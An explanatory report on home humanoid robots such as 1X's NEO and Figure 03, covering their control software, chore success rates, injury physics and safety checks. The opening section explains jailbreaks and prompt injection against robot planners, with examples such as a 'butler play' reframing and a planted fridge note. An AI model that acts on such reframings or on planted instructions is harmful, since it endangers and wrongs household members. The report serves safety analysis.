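# Humanoid robots in the home: physical safety and jailbroken language-model controllers

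## Home humanoids and jailbreaks: the background

A home humanoid is a general-purpose robot with arms, hands, and either legs or a mobile base, built to do household chores. Its owner asks for something out loud, a language model works out the steps, and other software moves the body. Several companies want to sell home humanoids, and one of them, the Norwegian-founded 1X, has taken preorders since October 2025. The robot's safety depends partly on its body, as with any heavy appliance, and partly on its language model, because people can persuade language models to do things that developers trained them to refuse.

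Home and factory robots have traditionally been kept safe by limiting either what they can do or who can get near them. A robot vacuum is a low disc with weak motors that does one job, and when its software goes badly wrong, it gets stuck under the sofa or drags a mess across the carpet. A factory arm can be strong enough to kill, so it traditionally repeats a programmed movement inside a cage. The staff are trained, and opening the gate stops the machine. A home humanoid has neither protection. People would not buy one without the strength to carry shopping and the reach to empty a cupboard, and it works close to toddlers, guests and grandparents who have had no training.

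Homes are also harder settings for robots than factories. *π0.5* (2025), an announcement from Physical Intelligence, a company that builds robot-control models, ranks doing even a simple task correctly in a new place with new objects as a bigger challenge than dexterity or acrobatics, because every home is different. *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, from the humanoid maker Figure, says living rooms are difficult because objects lie scattered unpredictably, furniture leaves narrow paths, and towels and pillows change shape in the hand. An engineer can specify every position a factory arm will take, but can't do the same for a robot in a living room. A robot that can pick up almost anything can also cause harm with what it picks up, including the knives, kettles, bleach and other people's medicine found in an ordinary house.

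### Planners, refusals, jailbreaks and injections

The planner turns a request into a sequence of steps or goals. It is a language model, or a vision-language model that takes in camera images as well as words. If someone asks for the mug on the table to go in the dishwasher, the planner produces steps such as "go to the table, pick up the mug, go to the dishwasher, open it, put the mug on the rack, close it." Separate, faster software moves the joints. In the design that Figure's *Helix* describes, a slow model handles the goals while a fast one outputs movements 200 times a second.

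A language model trained only to predict text does not consistently refuse harmful requests. Developers then use refusal training to teach it to decline them. For example, if someone asks a robot to open the lodger's letters and read them aloud, a model with good refusal training declines.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its refusal training should prevent. For example, the same person might come back and ask for a short play in which a butler reads out the post, with the lodger's letters as props. If the robot now reads the letters, the new request is a jailbreak. It changes only the framing, and reading the letters does the same harm. This can work because the model has learned to refuse based on how a request is presented, and the same request can be presented in many ways.

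Prompt injection is a different attack, in which the model finds an instruction in material it reads, sees or hears and follows it as if its user had given it. For example, the owner sends the robot to the fridge for milk, the robot reads a note on the fridge door that says to water the plants, and it waters them. Refusal training doesn't prevent this, because watering plants is harmless and the robot's mistake is about whose instructions to follow. A model could therefore be excellent at declining harmful requests and still be very vulnerable to injection. Whoever wrote the note may never have spoken to the robot or met its owner.

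With a chatbot, both tricks normally produce only text, and a person has to act on it before anyone gets hurt. A robot controlled by a language model can act on the model's output without that person.

### The products in December 2026

1X opened preorders for its robot, NEO, on 28 October 2025. The company's announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), set the price at $20,000 for early buyers, or $499 a month for subscribers, whose robots would ship later. Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, adds that subscribers commit to six months, that the robot stands 5 feet 6 inches (168 cm) tall, and that a charge lasts four hours. NEO weighs 30 kg and has a soft body, but 1X says it can lift more than 68 kg, over twice its own weight, and carry 25 kg.

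Owners can give NEO a list of chores and a time to do them, or simply ask. A built-in language model handles conversation and uses earlier exchanges and camera images as context. Owners can book a 1X employee to guide the robot through chores it does not know. Jang and colleagues promise only that, from the first day, NEO will be able to fetch items, turn off the lights at night and open doors for guests. Opening doors poses a security problem because the robot has to tell guests from everybody else.

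1X said at launch that it would start delivering NEO in 2026, mainly in the United States, and expand to other markets from 2027. It has since opened a factory in Hayward, California. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* puts the plant's capacity at 10,000 robots in the first year, with a target of more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. It also reports that, according to the company, preorders filled the first year's capacity within five days. When the factory opened, the finished robots were going to 1X's own laboratory and home-testing programmes, and customer deliveries had not yet begun. Some robots will go to companies rather than households, under an agreement with the investment firm EQT to place up to 10,000 NEOs with its portfolio companies between 2026 and 2030.

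In early December, it remains unclear whether any private customer has a NEO at home. According to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*, 1X plans to reach its first private customers in the United States by the end of 2026, now less than four weeks away. *1X NEO Review (2026)*, a blog post of 9 October (Mchunu, 2026), still describes the robot as available for preorder. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), published by the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра on 25 October, reports that NEO was already on sale and worked under the control of an operator in a virtual-reality headset, but a robot can be on sale long before anyone has one at home.

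Figure, a Californian company, designed its Figure 03 robot with homes in mind but is behind 1X commercially. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) lists the robot at 173 cm and 61 kg, twice NEO's weight, with a top walking speed of 1.2 metres a second and a load limit of 20 kg. Figure 03 has soft, washable coverings, cameras in its palms and fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams. Its predecessor, Figure 02, worked in a BMW car factory. According to Sacra's *Figure's Home-Data Strategy*, the company wants to work out how a robot can cope with ordinary homes before selling one to households, partly by gathering video inside homes.

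Tesla plans to build a few hundred of its Optimus humanoids in 2026, then thousands, then tens of thousands a year by 2028, and Elon Musk wants the price below $20,000. The Chinese company Unitree already sells two humanoids, the G1 and the H1, as The Next Web notes, and Agibot, UBTECH and Fourier Intelligence are pursuing the same market with state subsidies. The humanoids that anyone can buy are still some way from being able to do housework.

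Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, of which a few thousand at most do useful work. Buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment. Agility Robotics, which has the longest commercial record in the field, took in $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots in that time. For safety, the small number of working robots matters more than the small revenues, because it leaves the makers of home humanoids with almost no household accident record to consult, whereas a car maker can look up how often its cars hurt people. For now, the evidence has to come from laboratory tests, simulations and what engineers know about other machines.

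### How well a humanoid does chores in a strange house

The best recent measure of ability comes from Figure, which published results on 17 September 2026 for Helix 2.5, the model that controls its Figure 03 robot. Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and tested the robot in them without any new training, according to its chief executive (Adcock, 2026). The robot completed 56% of its trials. An otherwise identical model that had not been trained on Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%, by the company's headline figure.

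That data is a collection called Index. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app the company uses to gather physical data directly from people, after outside vendors failed to supply enough data of the quality and variety it wanted. According to Fox, more than 90,000 people contribute each week, together adding about 35 minutes of recorded experience every second.

*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a detailed post on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, reproduces the counts and the rules. Each of the three chores had 140 trials.

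| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making the bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners at the head of the bed, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

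The 35 successes in 420 trials are a success rate of 8.3%. Figure's chart rounds this to 8% and its text gives 9%, but the difference is too small to matter.

Trials earned no partial credit, and the robot had one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. People scattered the toys and rumpled the bedding for each trial without copying a fixed arrangement. Both models had the same design and the same training on the three chores, so the gap between 8% and 56% is due to Index.

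The house and the objects were new to the robot, but Figure had already trained a separate version of the model for each of the three chores, using data from other places. Some of the company's competitors dispute even this narrower claim. According to the headline of 新浪科技's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), they say the model does not generalise at all. The jump in the table is hard to reconcile with that objection if "generalise" means coping with an unfamiliar bedroom, but if it means doing a job the robot has never practised, the trials did not test it.

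A robot with a 40% success rate on the toy task may still handle individual toys well. If each of the 14 toys had the same independent chance of reaching the basket, that chance would be about 94%. Chores involve many small actions, so even a low error rate per action can make the whole chore likely to fail. The same arithmetic applies to dangerous errors. If a robot handled 100 objects a day and did something hazardous with one in 10,000, it would cause a hazard about every 100 days, even though that error rate would be superb by the standards of the table.

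Figure's percentages don't show how close the robot came to hurting anyone. When a person had to step in for safety, the testers stopped the trial and counted it as a failure. That was the right way to measure ability, but it means the 183 failures combine any safety interventions with ordinary mistakes, such as leaving toys behind the sofa. A family deciding whether to live with the robot would want the number of safety interventions reported separately.

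### Three sources of harm

A robot carrying a pan of hot water across a kitchen could scald someone in three quite different ways.

A robot's hardware can fail even when the request is reasonable and the plan is sound. For example, a knee motor could give out or a camera could cut out, making the robot drop a pan.

The planner can produce an unsafe plan even when the request is innocent and every part of the robot works. For example, if the plan doesn't account for a two-year-old nearby, the robot may put a pan exactly where the plan specified, with its handle sticking out from the edge of a low table next to the child.

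Someone can also make the robot misbehave deliberately. A visitor might jailbreak the planner, a stranger might plant an instruction where the robot will read it, or an intruder might get in over the network or through the link that a remote operator uses. The robot then does what that person wanted, possibly without making any errors. The person may also be the owner, which is awkward for a manufacturer because the owner paid for the robot and has every right to give it orders, but other people in the house are affected by the results.

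The water is equally hot in all three cases, but each case needs different evidence that the robot is safe. Engineers can measure motor and sensor failure rates on a test bench and lower them by adding a second sensor or a brake. When a planner misjudges, there is no broken part to find. Its error rate depends on the homes and requests it encounters, so testers need to try it in many homes with many ordinary requests, and count harms as well as finished chores.

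Deliberate misuse has no natural rate. If a planner refuses a harmful request in 999 of 1,000 phrasings, an accidental phrasing is unlikely to get through. But an attacker searches for the one that works, uses it every time, and can share it with other people whose robots run the same model.

The categories overlap. An injected instruction works only because the planner follows orders from the wrong source, and a robot with a worn joint is more dangerous when someone wants to use it to do harm. Fixing one problem can also leave the others unchanged. Better motors don't prevent a robot from leaving a pan on the edge of a table, and neither does a planner that refuses every harmful request, since the request may only have been to clear the stove.

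## From a spoken request to movement

A man asks his home humanoid, "Bring me my evening pills." The pills are in the bathroom, in an organiser with a compartment for each part of the day. Before the robot takes a step, its software has to work out what he said, whether he was talking to the robot, who he is, where the pills are and how to get them. Then it has to move the robot's body. If the errand takes two minutes, a robot that commands its motors 1,000 times a second will issue 120,000 sets of commands.

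Each stage uses the output of the one before it, so an early mistake can persist even if every later stage works correctly. For example, if an early stage selects the wrong medicine, a robot with excellent balance will still deliver it.

### Who is asking, and for what

Speech recognition converts sound from the microphones into text. Mistakes that produce nonsense are fairly harmless because the robot can ask the man to repeat himself, but plausible mistakes are worse. For example, if the kettle drowns out the word "evening", the remaining text is still a sensible request, and a later stage may choose the morning compartment.

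Some systems skip the transcript. 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) describes a speech-to-speech model that extracts the user's goal from the whole conversation. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* lists audio among the inputs of the company's newest planner, so a developer can feed it the man's voice directly. A model that has followed the conversation can work out what "no, the other ones" refers to, which isn't clear from a transcript of that sentence alone. But unless the developer also runs an ordinary speech recogniser, there is no separate record of the words to compare with the goal.

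The robot also has to tell whether anyone is talking to it. Tomorrow's World Today reports that NEO has a feature called Audio Intelligence for this purpose. The input is sound and the output is essentially yes or no. If the feature misses a request, the man has to ask again, but if it mistakes television dialogue for a request, the robot could act on it.

Once the robot detects that someone is addressing it, it still has to identify the speaker. Speaker identification uses the voice, and perhaps a face from the cameras, to produce a name or "unknown". The meaning of the request depends on the result, because "my" refers to different pills when the man's wife says the same sentence. If the robot treats every voice as its owner's, a visiting twelve-year-old can order the pills too.

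### Finding the pills and making a plan

Scene understanding turns camera images and the robot's joint positions into an account of what is where. For this errand, it has to find the organiser, distinguish it from the wife's identical one, and detect the grandchild in the hallway. The account may be an explicit list of objects or only a pattern of activity inside a neural network.

An explicit list seems to help. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested different ways of connecting a planner to a VLA on a two-armed tabletop robot, mostly in simulation. The robot did better when the planner first drew boxes around the objects and used them to write a description than when it worked from the raw image. It did better still when the simulator supplied facts about which objects were touching. The image already contains nearly all of this information,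 so the planner must have been failing to use it. One explanation the paper offers is that vision-language models tend to ignore images as tasks get harder. In the bathroom, the planner could plan around where pill organisers usually are and miss the one on the floor.

The planner takes the goal and the scene and produces a list of steps, such as "go to the bathroom, pick up the blue organiser, take it to the man in the armchair." A robot following a feasible plan might still bring a week's supply to someone who should only handle one dose, or leave the organiser where a child can reach it. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, includes a safety test question based on a real injury report, in which a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

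The man may also have taken his evening pills already. Hu and colleagues gave their planner a record of its last one, three or five steps, or of the whole episode so far, and the length of the record made little difference. But their short tabletop tasks included nothing like a dose taken three hours earlier. A robot that handles medicine therefore needs a proper medication record, not just a longer log.

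The same experiments found that letting the planner reason before answering improved results for every model tested, while model size hardly mattered. Manufacturers therefore have a good commercial reason to choose a small, cheap planner. But Hu and colleagues measured task completion, and a model that can put a mug on a plate may still be too small to recognise that the pills belong to someone else.

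### Calling skills from a fixed list

There are two main designs for turning a plan in words into movement. In one, engineers give the robot a fixed list of skills, such as "go to", "pick up" and "open", and the planner can call only those skills. Each skill has its own low-level controller.

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field, trace the use of large language models as robot planners to early systems such as SayCan. SayCan, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, scores every available skill by multiplying two probabilities:

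score = P(the skill is a useful next step, given the request) × P(the skill will succeed, given the current situation)

The language model supplies the first probability, and a separate model trained on the robot's experience supplies the second. For example, when the robot is in the living room, the language model might rate "pick up the organiser" at 0.6 and "go to the bathroom" at 0.3. The organiser is out of reach, so picking it up has a 0.05 chance of success, while going to the bathroom has a 0.9 chance. Multiplying the probabilities gives scores of 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the bathroom. After each skill, the robot scores the whole list of skills again.

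This method keeps a language model's suggestions within what the robot can physically do, but neither probability measures harm. "Hand over the organiser" gets a high score whenever it is relevant and feasible, regardless of who would receive it.

Code as Policies, from the same period, has the language model write a short program that calls functions for seeing and moving. A program can contain loops and conditions, so the robot can search three shelves in turn and stop when it finds the organiser. ProgPrompt gives the model a list of available actions and objects, formatted like the start of a program, and has it write the rest. The finished program can include checks, such as whether a cupboard is open before the robot reaches inside.

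With either approach, the output is a series of calls, each naming a skill and usually an object. If the planner calls a skill that doesn't exist, the software rejects the call and the robot stands still, but an existing skill applied to the wrong object runs normally. The list of skills limits the robot, because a planner can't call "throw" if nobody built it. However, someone who jailbreaks the planner may need only ordinary skills such as "pick up" and "hand over", which are enough to give a child a box of opioids.

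The fixed list also limits what the robot can do. Engineers have to build or train every skill, and in a house the robot will soon need one they didn't think of. If the cupboard has a child lock and the robot has no skill for opening it, the robot can't bring the man his pills.

### Producing movement with a VLA

In the other main design, a VLA maps images and an instruction to movement without choosing from a list. Li and colleagues describe three parts. A visual encoder turns camera images into numerical features, a language model combines those features with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into robot commands. In the survey's notation, slightly simplified, the whole model is a probability distribution

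π(a | o, l)

where a is the next action, o is what the robot has observed so far and l is the instruction in words.

Decoders work in several ways. RT-2, an influential early VLA, treated movements as extra words in the language model's vocabulary and produced them one at a time, which is slow for a body with many joints. Later decoders output continuous values, either in a single pass or by starting from random numbers and refining them over a few rounds into a smooth movement.

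Developers train most VLAs by imitation, adjusting the model to make the actions in recorded demonstrations more probable. The basic training objective rewards matching the demonstrator and has no term for declining a request, even a harmful one. Hu and colleagues add that training a vision-language model on robot movements often severely damages its original reasoning. That is one reason many developers keep a separate planner above the VLA.

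Physical Intelligence's π0.5 is a middle case because it uses one model for both jobs. Given "clean the bedroom", the model first generates a short written instruction, such as "pick up the pillow", and then outputs 50 joint actions covering the next second. The instruction is easy to read, but the movement may not match what the robot was supposed to do. When the company asked robots to put particular unfamiliar objects in a drawer, their behaviour matched the request 94% of the time, compared with 86% for full cleaning tasks in new homes.

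### Helix 02, from goal to balance

Figure's Helix 02 passes learned internal signals, not written steps, between its parts. According to the company's *Introducing Helix 02*, these parts are System 2, System 1 and System 0, from slowest to fastest.

System 2 takes in images and language and handles the goal. It can deal with requests such as "Walk to the dishwasher and open it". Its output is a latent vector, a list of numbers that only the next network uses. Figure says it trained both networks of the original Helix together, so errors in the robot's movements adjusted the slow network as well as the fast one. Over many examples, the numbers came to carry whatever information helped the fast network move the robot correctly. Nobody assigned meanings to the numbers, and none of them stands for "evening" or "pills".

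System 1 combines that vector with input from the head cameras, palm cameras, fingertip sensors and joints, and outputs a target position for every joint 200 times a second. Errors at this stage are physical, such as the hand closing on the wrong compartment, taking two tablets instead of one, or knocking over a glass on the way.

Figure has demonstrated something close to the pill errand. In one of its videos, a robot takes a single pill out of an organiser, relying on a palm camera and its sense of touch when its hand blocks the head camera's view, as it often does in this task. The dexterity is impressive, but the video does not show how often the robot takes out two pills by mistake, which someone on heart medication would want to know.

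System 0 keeps the robot upright. It reads the joint positions and the body's motion and sends motor commands 1,000 times a second. Figure trained it entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments, to reproduce over 1,000 hours of human movement. The network has 10 million parameters and replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code. Engineers can review code line by line, but they have to judge a network mainly by how it behaves in tests.

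Figure says that System 0 ensures the robot carries out every motion "smoothly, safely, and stably". That can only be true of safety in a narrow sense, such as recovering from a stumble on the bath mat, because the network receives neither images nor words. It can't distinguish a pill organiser from a kitchen knife, and if System 1 directs a foot towards a sleeping cat, System 0 can't detect the cat.

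In Figure's main demonstration, the robot took four minutes and 61 actions to unload and reload a dishwasher, or about one action every four seconds. According to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, Helix 02 had the advantage of training data from the places where it would work. IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026) reports that its successor, Helix 2.5, had half as much task-specific data for the 30-home trials.

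### What happens in an eighth of a second

System 2 in the original Helix ran at 7 to 9 updates a second. At 8 Hz, one update lasts 125 milliseconds. Combining that rate with the faster layers of Helix 02 gives the following:

| Layer | Rate | Time per output | Outputs during one language-level update |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2: language and goals | about 8 Hz | 125 ms | 1 |
| System 1: joint targets | 200 Hz | 5 ms | 25 |
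| System 0: balance and motor commands | 1,000 Hz | 1 ms | 125 |

At 7 Hz the last column would contain about 29 joint targets and 143 motor commands, and at 9 Hz about 22 and 111.

The vector is also slightly out of date. If System 2 takes the full 125 milliseconds to process an image, its output describes the room as it was 125 milliseconds earlier. System 1 uses that output until the next one arrives 125 milliseconds later, when the information is a quarter of a second old. A Figure 03 walking at its top speed of 1.2 metres a second covers 30 cm in that time. Figure trained the original Helix with a matching delay, so System 1 learned to work with a goal that lags behind the images. System 1 also receives new images itself and can adjust the robot's grip if the organiser slides.

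It can't change the errand by itself. If the man calls out, "Stop, those are my wife's," speech recognition and System 2 have to process his words before they can affect the hand.

The rates also limit the time available for safety checks. A program that compares joint targets with a table of limits can finish in five milliseconds. If a second language model needs one second to judge whether an action is wise, the robot will produce 200 joint targets before the check finishes. A developer can make the robot wait for the slow check at each step, or use it only on goals, which change less often.

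### Redwood and the newer software in NEO

1X divides the work differently in Redwood, the VLA it announced for NEO in June 2025. A language model outside the robot extracts the goal from the conversation, and another program, also outside the robot, converts that goal into a vector. Redwood receives the vector along with camera images, joint positions and joint forces. It has 160 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for System 2 in the original Helix. It runs on the robot at about 5 Hz and outputs commands for the arms, hands, walking and pelvis together.

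NEO therefore had a stage that Helix lacks, in which the goal had been extracted from the conversation but was still text. At that stage, a program could check "bring the evening pills" against a list of what the speaker may ask for. Converting the command to a vector loses some detail, because similar sentences can become similar vectors. This helps when someone rephrases a request, but it can also make "bring his pills" hard to distinguish from "bring her pills".

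The split also makes voice control depend on a network connection. 1X put Redwood on the robot so that it would work in basements and homes with poor internet, but the language model 1X described ran elsewhere. Reports on the product call NEO's language model "built-in", which could mean that it comes with the robot or that it runs on the robot. If it runs elsewhere, a family whose broadband fails while the robot is carrying something hot might be unable to direct it by voice.

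Redwood is now only part of the system. According to 1X's *Latest AI Updates*, a world model has been NEO's "cognitive core" since January 2026. A world model predicts what will happen next, and 1X had previously used this one to evaluate NEO's actions by predicting their outcomes. AAP's *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*, a company release, describes how the new system works. The model takes a spoken or typed request and the robot's view of the room, and generates images of what the robot might do. An inverse dynamics model then works out which movements would produce what the images show.

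In this design, the plan is roughly a short video of the robot carrying out the request. A person could watch it, and a program could check it for collisions. But the video is a prediction, so it could show the lid coming off neatly when the real organiser would spill fourteen tablets on the floor.

### Gemini Robotics 2 and the written hand-over

Google DeepMind keeps the planner and the VLA separate and has them communicate in ordinary language. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced the current version on 30 July. Gemini Robotics ER 2 handles conversation, planning and progress tracking, while a VLA called Gemini Robotics 2 produces the movement. For the first time, Google's VLA controls a whole humanoid. Asked to put a watering can in a green bin on a bottom shelf, the Apollo 2 robot walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it to the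 shelves and put it in place.

Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, explain that developers declare a VLA or a navigation program as a "tool" that the planner can call. This resembles the old list of skills, except that one tool, the VLA, accepts almost any instruction in plain words. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) states that the planner outputs only text, so a developer can log or block every instruction before the robot moves.

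Hu and colleagues describe such systems with two distributions. The planner, π(l | o, I), chooses an instruction l from the observations o and the user's request I. The VLA, π(a | o, l), chooses an action a from the observations and the planner's instruction, without receiving the original request. If the man asked for his own pills and the planner writes "pick up the pill organiser", the VLA has to choose between two organisers without being told which is his.

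*Gemini Robotics 1.5* measured how much the planner matters. On eight long tasks with two-armed robots, Google's system failed 22% of the time. Bad plans or instructions accounted for 9 percentage points, ending a step too early or too late for 4, and failed movements for 9. When the researchers replaced the specialised planner with the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash and kept the same VLA, the overall failure rate rose to 44.5%, with planning failures rising to 25.5% and movement failures to 13%. The weaker planner may have given instructions that were harder to carry out, in which case a movement failure such as a dropped organiser could stem from the planner rather than the arm.

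A VLA that handles its own movement still needs something to keep the robot standing. *CLIFT* (2026) ran a humanoid on Gemini Robotics On-Device, a version that fits on the robot's own computer. The VLA set the angles of the arms and hands, the walking velocity and the heading, and a separate learned balance controller turned these into commands for all the joints. The VLA planned 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and did not plan again until that movement had finished. At Figure 03's top walking speed, a robot would travel almost two metres on one plan, and only the balance controller would react during that time.

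Google DeepMind forbids using ER 2 for safety-critical work, including healthcare and other areas where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. On a plain reading, that rules out fetching prescription medicine. It may also rule out much housework, since even a dropped pan can hurt someone or damage property.

### Checking whether it worked

After each movement, cameras and other sensors record what changed. Some part of the system then uses the latest observation and the current instruction to judge whether the step is finished, and decides whether to continue, try again or stop. If it judges the step finished too early, the robot returns to the armchair empty-handed, and if it does so too late, the robot keeps pulling at a lid that has already come off.

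Hu and colleagues compared three rules for returning control to the planner. Returning control when a detector reported that a step had succeeded worked consistently well, even when the detector made a moderate number of mistakes. However, the detector had access to the simulator's own data, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have. Having the planner estimate in advance how long a step would take worked worst. A fixed timer was a reasonable compromise, and they recommend four to eight seconds. That is fine for a chore but too long when a child has just walked into the room, because the robot's knowledge of what a child is is in the planner.

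Judging progress from video is still difficult. Hansen and Xu asked ER 2 to sort video frames into five levels of task completion, and it chose correctly 57.4% of the time. Random guessing would average 20% if the levels were equally common. ER 2 did better at finding the moment when an important event happened, with 91.3% accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. If the robot is also filling a glass of water for the pills, a tap running at six litres a minute adds 96 ml in that time. The original Helix tracked progress in its fast network, which estimated the percentage of the task completed each time it output a set of joint targets.

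Feedback to the controller should also include whether people are nearby. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when someone was nearby and resumed work when the area was clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Stopping whenever someone is nearby also suits a workshop better than a living room, because a robot has to come within arm's reach of a man to bring him his pills.

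### Which stages a check can read

A check needs something it can interpret, and the designs differ in how much of that they provide.

| What one stage passes to the next | Who or what can read it | What a check could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript or stated goal | People and programs | A forbidden request, or one from the wrong person |
| List of objects and positions | People and programs | A child nearby, or two identical organisers |
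| Written steps, code or skill calls | People and programs | The wrong medicine, or an unsafe place to leave it |
| Predicted images, in NEO's world model | People, and programs that analyse images | A visible spill or collision |
| Latent vector, in Helix and Helix 02 | Only the network trained to use it | Nothing directly |
| Joint targets and motor commands | Programs | Excessive speed, reach or force |

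Researchers can train another network to predict what a latent vector represents, but it will sometimes be wrong, and it may fail on the unusual requests that the check is meant to detect.

Software can check only some things from joint targets. It can verify that an elbow is moving slowly enough, but the arm moves in much the same way whether the organiser belongs to the man or to his wife. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) therefore recommends several layers, with a reasoning model above the VLA to judge meaning, controllers below it to handle collisions, balance and force, and safety functions specific to the hardware.

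Written steps are the most convenient place for a check, but they don't fully determine what the robot does. The VLA in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* can write out its next step and intended motion before moving, such as picking up a bottle with the left hand, so an observer can predict the movement. A neural network still generates that movement, with those words as input, and the robot may grasp the wrong bottle.

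In Helix 02, a check can examine the man's words before System 2 or the joint targets after System 1. The request "Bring me my evening pills" and the movement of carrying an organiser across a room are both harmless. The robot chooses which organiser to bring between those two points, in numbers that nobody can read. To catch a wrong choice before the robot reaches the armchair, the developer would need a separate system that uses the same cameras and independently determines whose pills the robot is holding.

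## How the machine can injure someone, and the limits built into it

A home humanoid can correctly bring a man his pill organiser and still trip on the rug and fall on him. It can also walk into people, trap their fingers, drop things on them or catch fire. All of these accidents can happen without an attacker or a bad plan. The damage from most of them depends on weight, speed and height, so engineers can estimate it before anyone buys the robot.

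### Falls and collisions

A moving robot carries kinetic energy E = ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. A falling robot releases energy E = mgh, where g is 9.81 m/s² and h is the distance its centre of mass drops. For an adult-sized humanoid falling from standing to lying on the floor, 0.7 m is a reasonable assumption for h. NEO's speeds come from 1X's specification page, *NEO*, and the Figure 03 numbers come from Fox.

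| Event | Assumptions | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| NEO walking | 30 kg at 1.4 m/s | 29 J |
| Figure 03 walking | 61 kg at 1.2 m/s | 44 J |
| NEO walking with its maximum load | 55 kg at 1.4 m/s | 54 J |
| NEO falling | 30 kg, 0.7 m drop | 206 J |
| Figure 03 falling | 61 kg, 0.7 m drop | 419 J |
| NEO running at its top speed | 30 kg at 6.2 m/s | 577 J |
| A 90 kg humanoid falling | 90 kg, 0.7 m drop | 618 J |

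When NEO falls, it releases seven times the energy it carries while walking, about as much as a 10 kg sack of potatoes dropped from 2.1 metres. In most falls the floor absorbs a large share of that energy, and an elbow that clips someone on the way down delivers only a little. NEO has no reason to run in a living room, so 1X could cap its indoor speed with very little loss of usefulness.

If a stiff, evenly weighted robot 168 cm tall tips over with its feet in place, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s whether it weighs 30 kg or 90 kg. But the 90 kg robot lands with three times the energy, and then presses down with about 880 newtons, compared with 290 for the 30 kg NEO. A frail person underneath may not be able to move it.

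Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 4 July 2026, says some humanoids are approaching 200 pounds (91 kg). It adds that Agility's robots work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. A robot used at home would not have that barrier around it.

### Children, frail people and pets

If the 30 kg NEO walks into someone at 1.4 m/s and the two briefly move together, conservation of momentum gives them a shared speed of 30 × 1.4 / (30 + M) m/s, where M is the person's mass in kilograms. The collision would only nudge a 75 kg adult, to 0.4 m/s, but a 12 kg toddler would reach 1.0 m/s and probably fall backwards.

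A toddler's head is at about the height of the robot's hips and hands. According to slides hosted by NIST, the US standards agency, a child's head is almost as soft as some limb muscles. A softer head deforms more under the same force, so a limit that protects adults may not protect children.

For an 85-year-old with brittle bones, falling may be more dangerous than the robot's contact itself, because a nudge that a 40-year-old would barely notice can end in a broken hip. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports a lawsuit by a parking attendant who says a Starship delivery robot, a roughly knee-high box on wheels, knocked her down in 2023. The claim is unproven, and the machine has little in common with a humanoid except that it shares space with people who aren't expecting it.

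A robot can step on a pet, or trip over it and fall on someone. Companies will have to learn from such accidents, but Koetsier (2026) says in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that the systems for doing this are about a decade less advanced for humanoids than for self-driving cars.

### What NEO's head-injury figure covers

1X publishes one injury measure for NEO, a Head Injury Criterion (HIC) below 250. Car-safety engineers use HIC to estimate how dangerous a blow is from the acceleration of a crash-test dummy's head:

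HIC = max { (t₂ − t₁) × [ (1 / (t₂ − t₁)) × ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5 }

Here a(t) is the head's acceleration in multiples of gravity, and t₁ and t₂ are the start and end of a time window, in seconds. The formula raises the average acceleration over the window to the power 2.5 and multiplies the result by the window's length. HIC is the highest value that any window gives, with windows usually limited to 15 or 36 milliseconds.

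Because HIC raises acceleration to the power of 2.5, short, violent blows score much higher than long, gentle ones. Padding that doubles the time a head takes to reach a given speed cuts HIC by about 65%, which is a strong reason to make the robot soft.

1X's figure of 250 is below the US crash-test limits for the 15-millisecond head injury criterion (HIC), which are 700 for an average adult male dummy and 390 for a dummy of a one-year-old. But 1X doesn't say what hit what, or how fast, and HIC depends heavily on both.

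NEO's hand has a listed top speed of 8 m/s. If it hits a 4.5 kg adult head at that speed with an effective mass of 0.5 kg, and the head accelerates steadily for 5 milliseconds until it matches the hand's speed, the head injury criterion (HIC) is about 5. If the whole robot topples stiffly onto a toddler sitting on the floor, the robot's head is moving at about 5.9 m/s when it hits the child's head, half a metre up. With an effective mass of 10 kg for the robot, a 3 kg child's head and the same 5 milliseconds, HIC is about 410. Padding that extends the contact to 10 milliseconds reduces it to about 145.

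These are rough estimates, and a real test could give quite different results, but they show that "under 250" could describe a demanding test or a very easy one.

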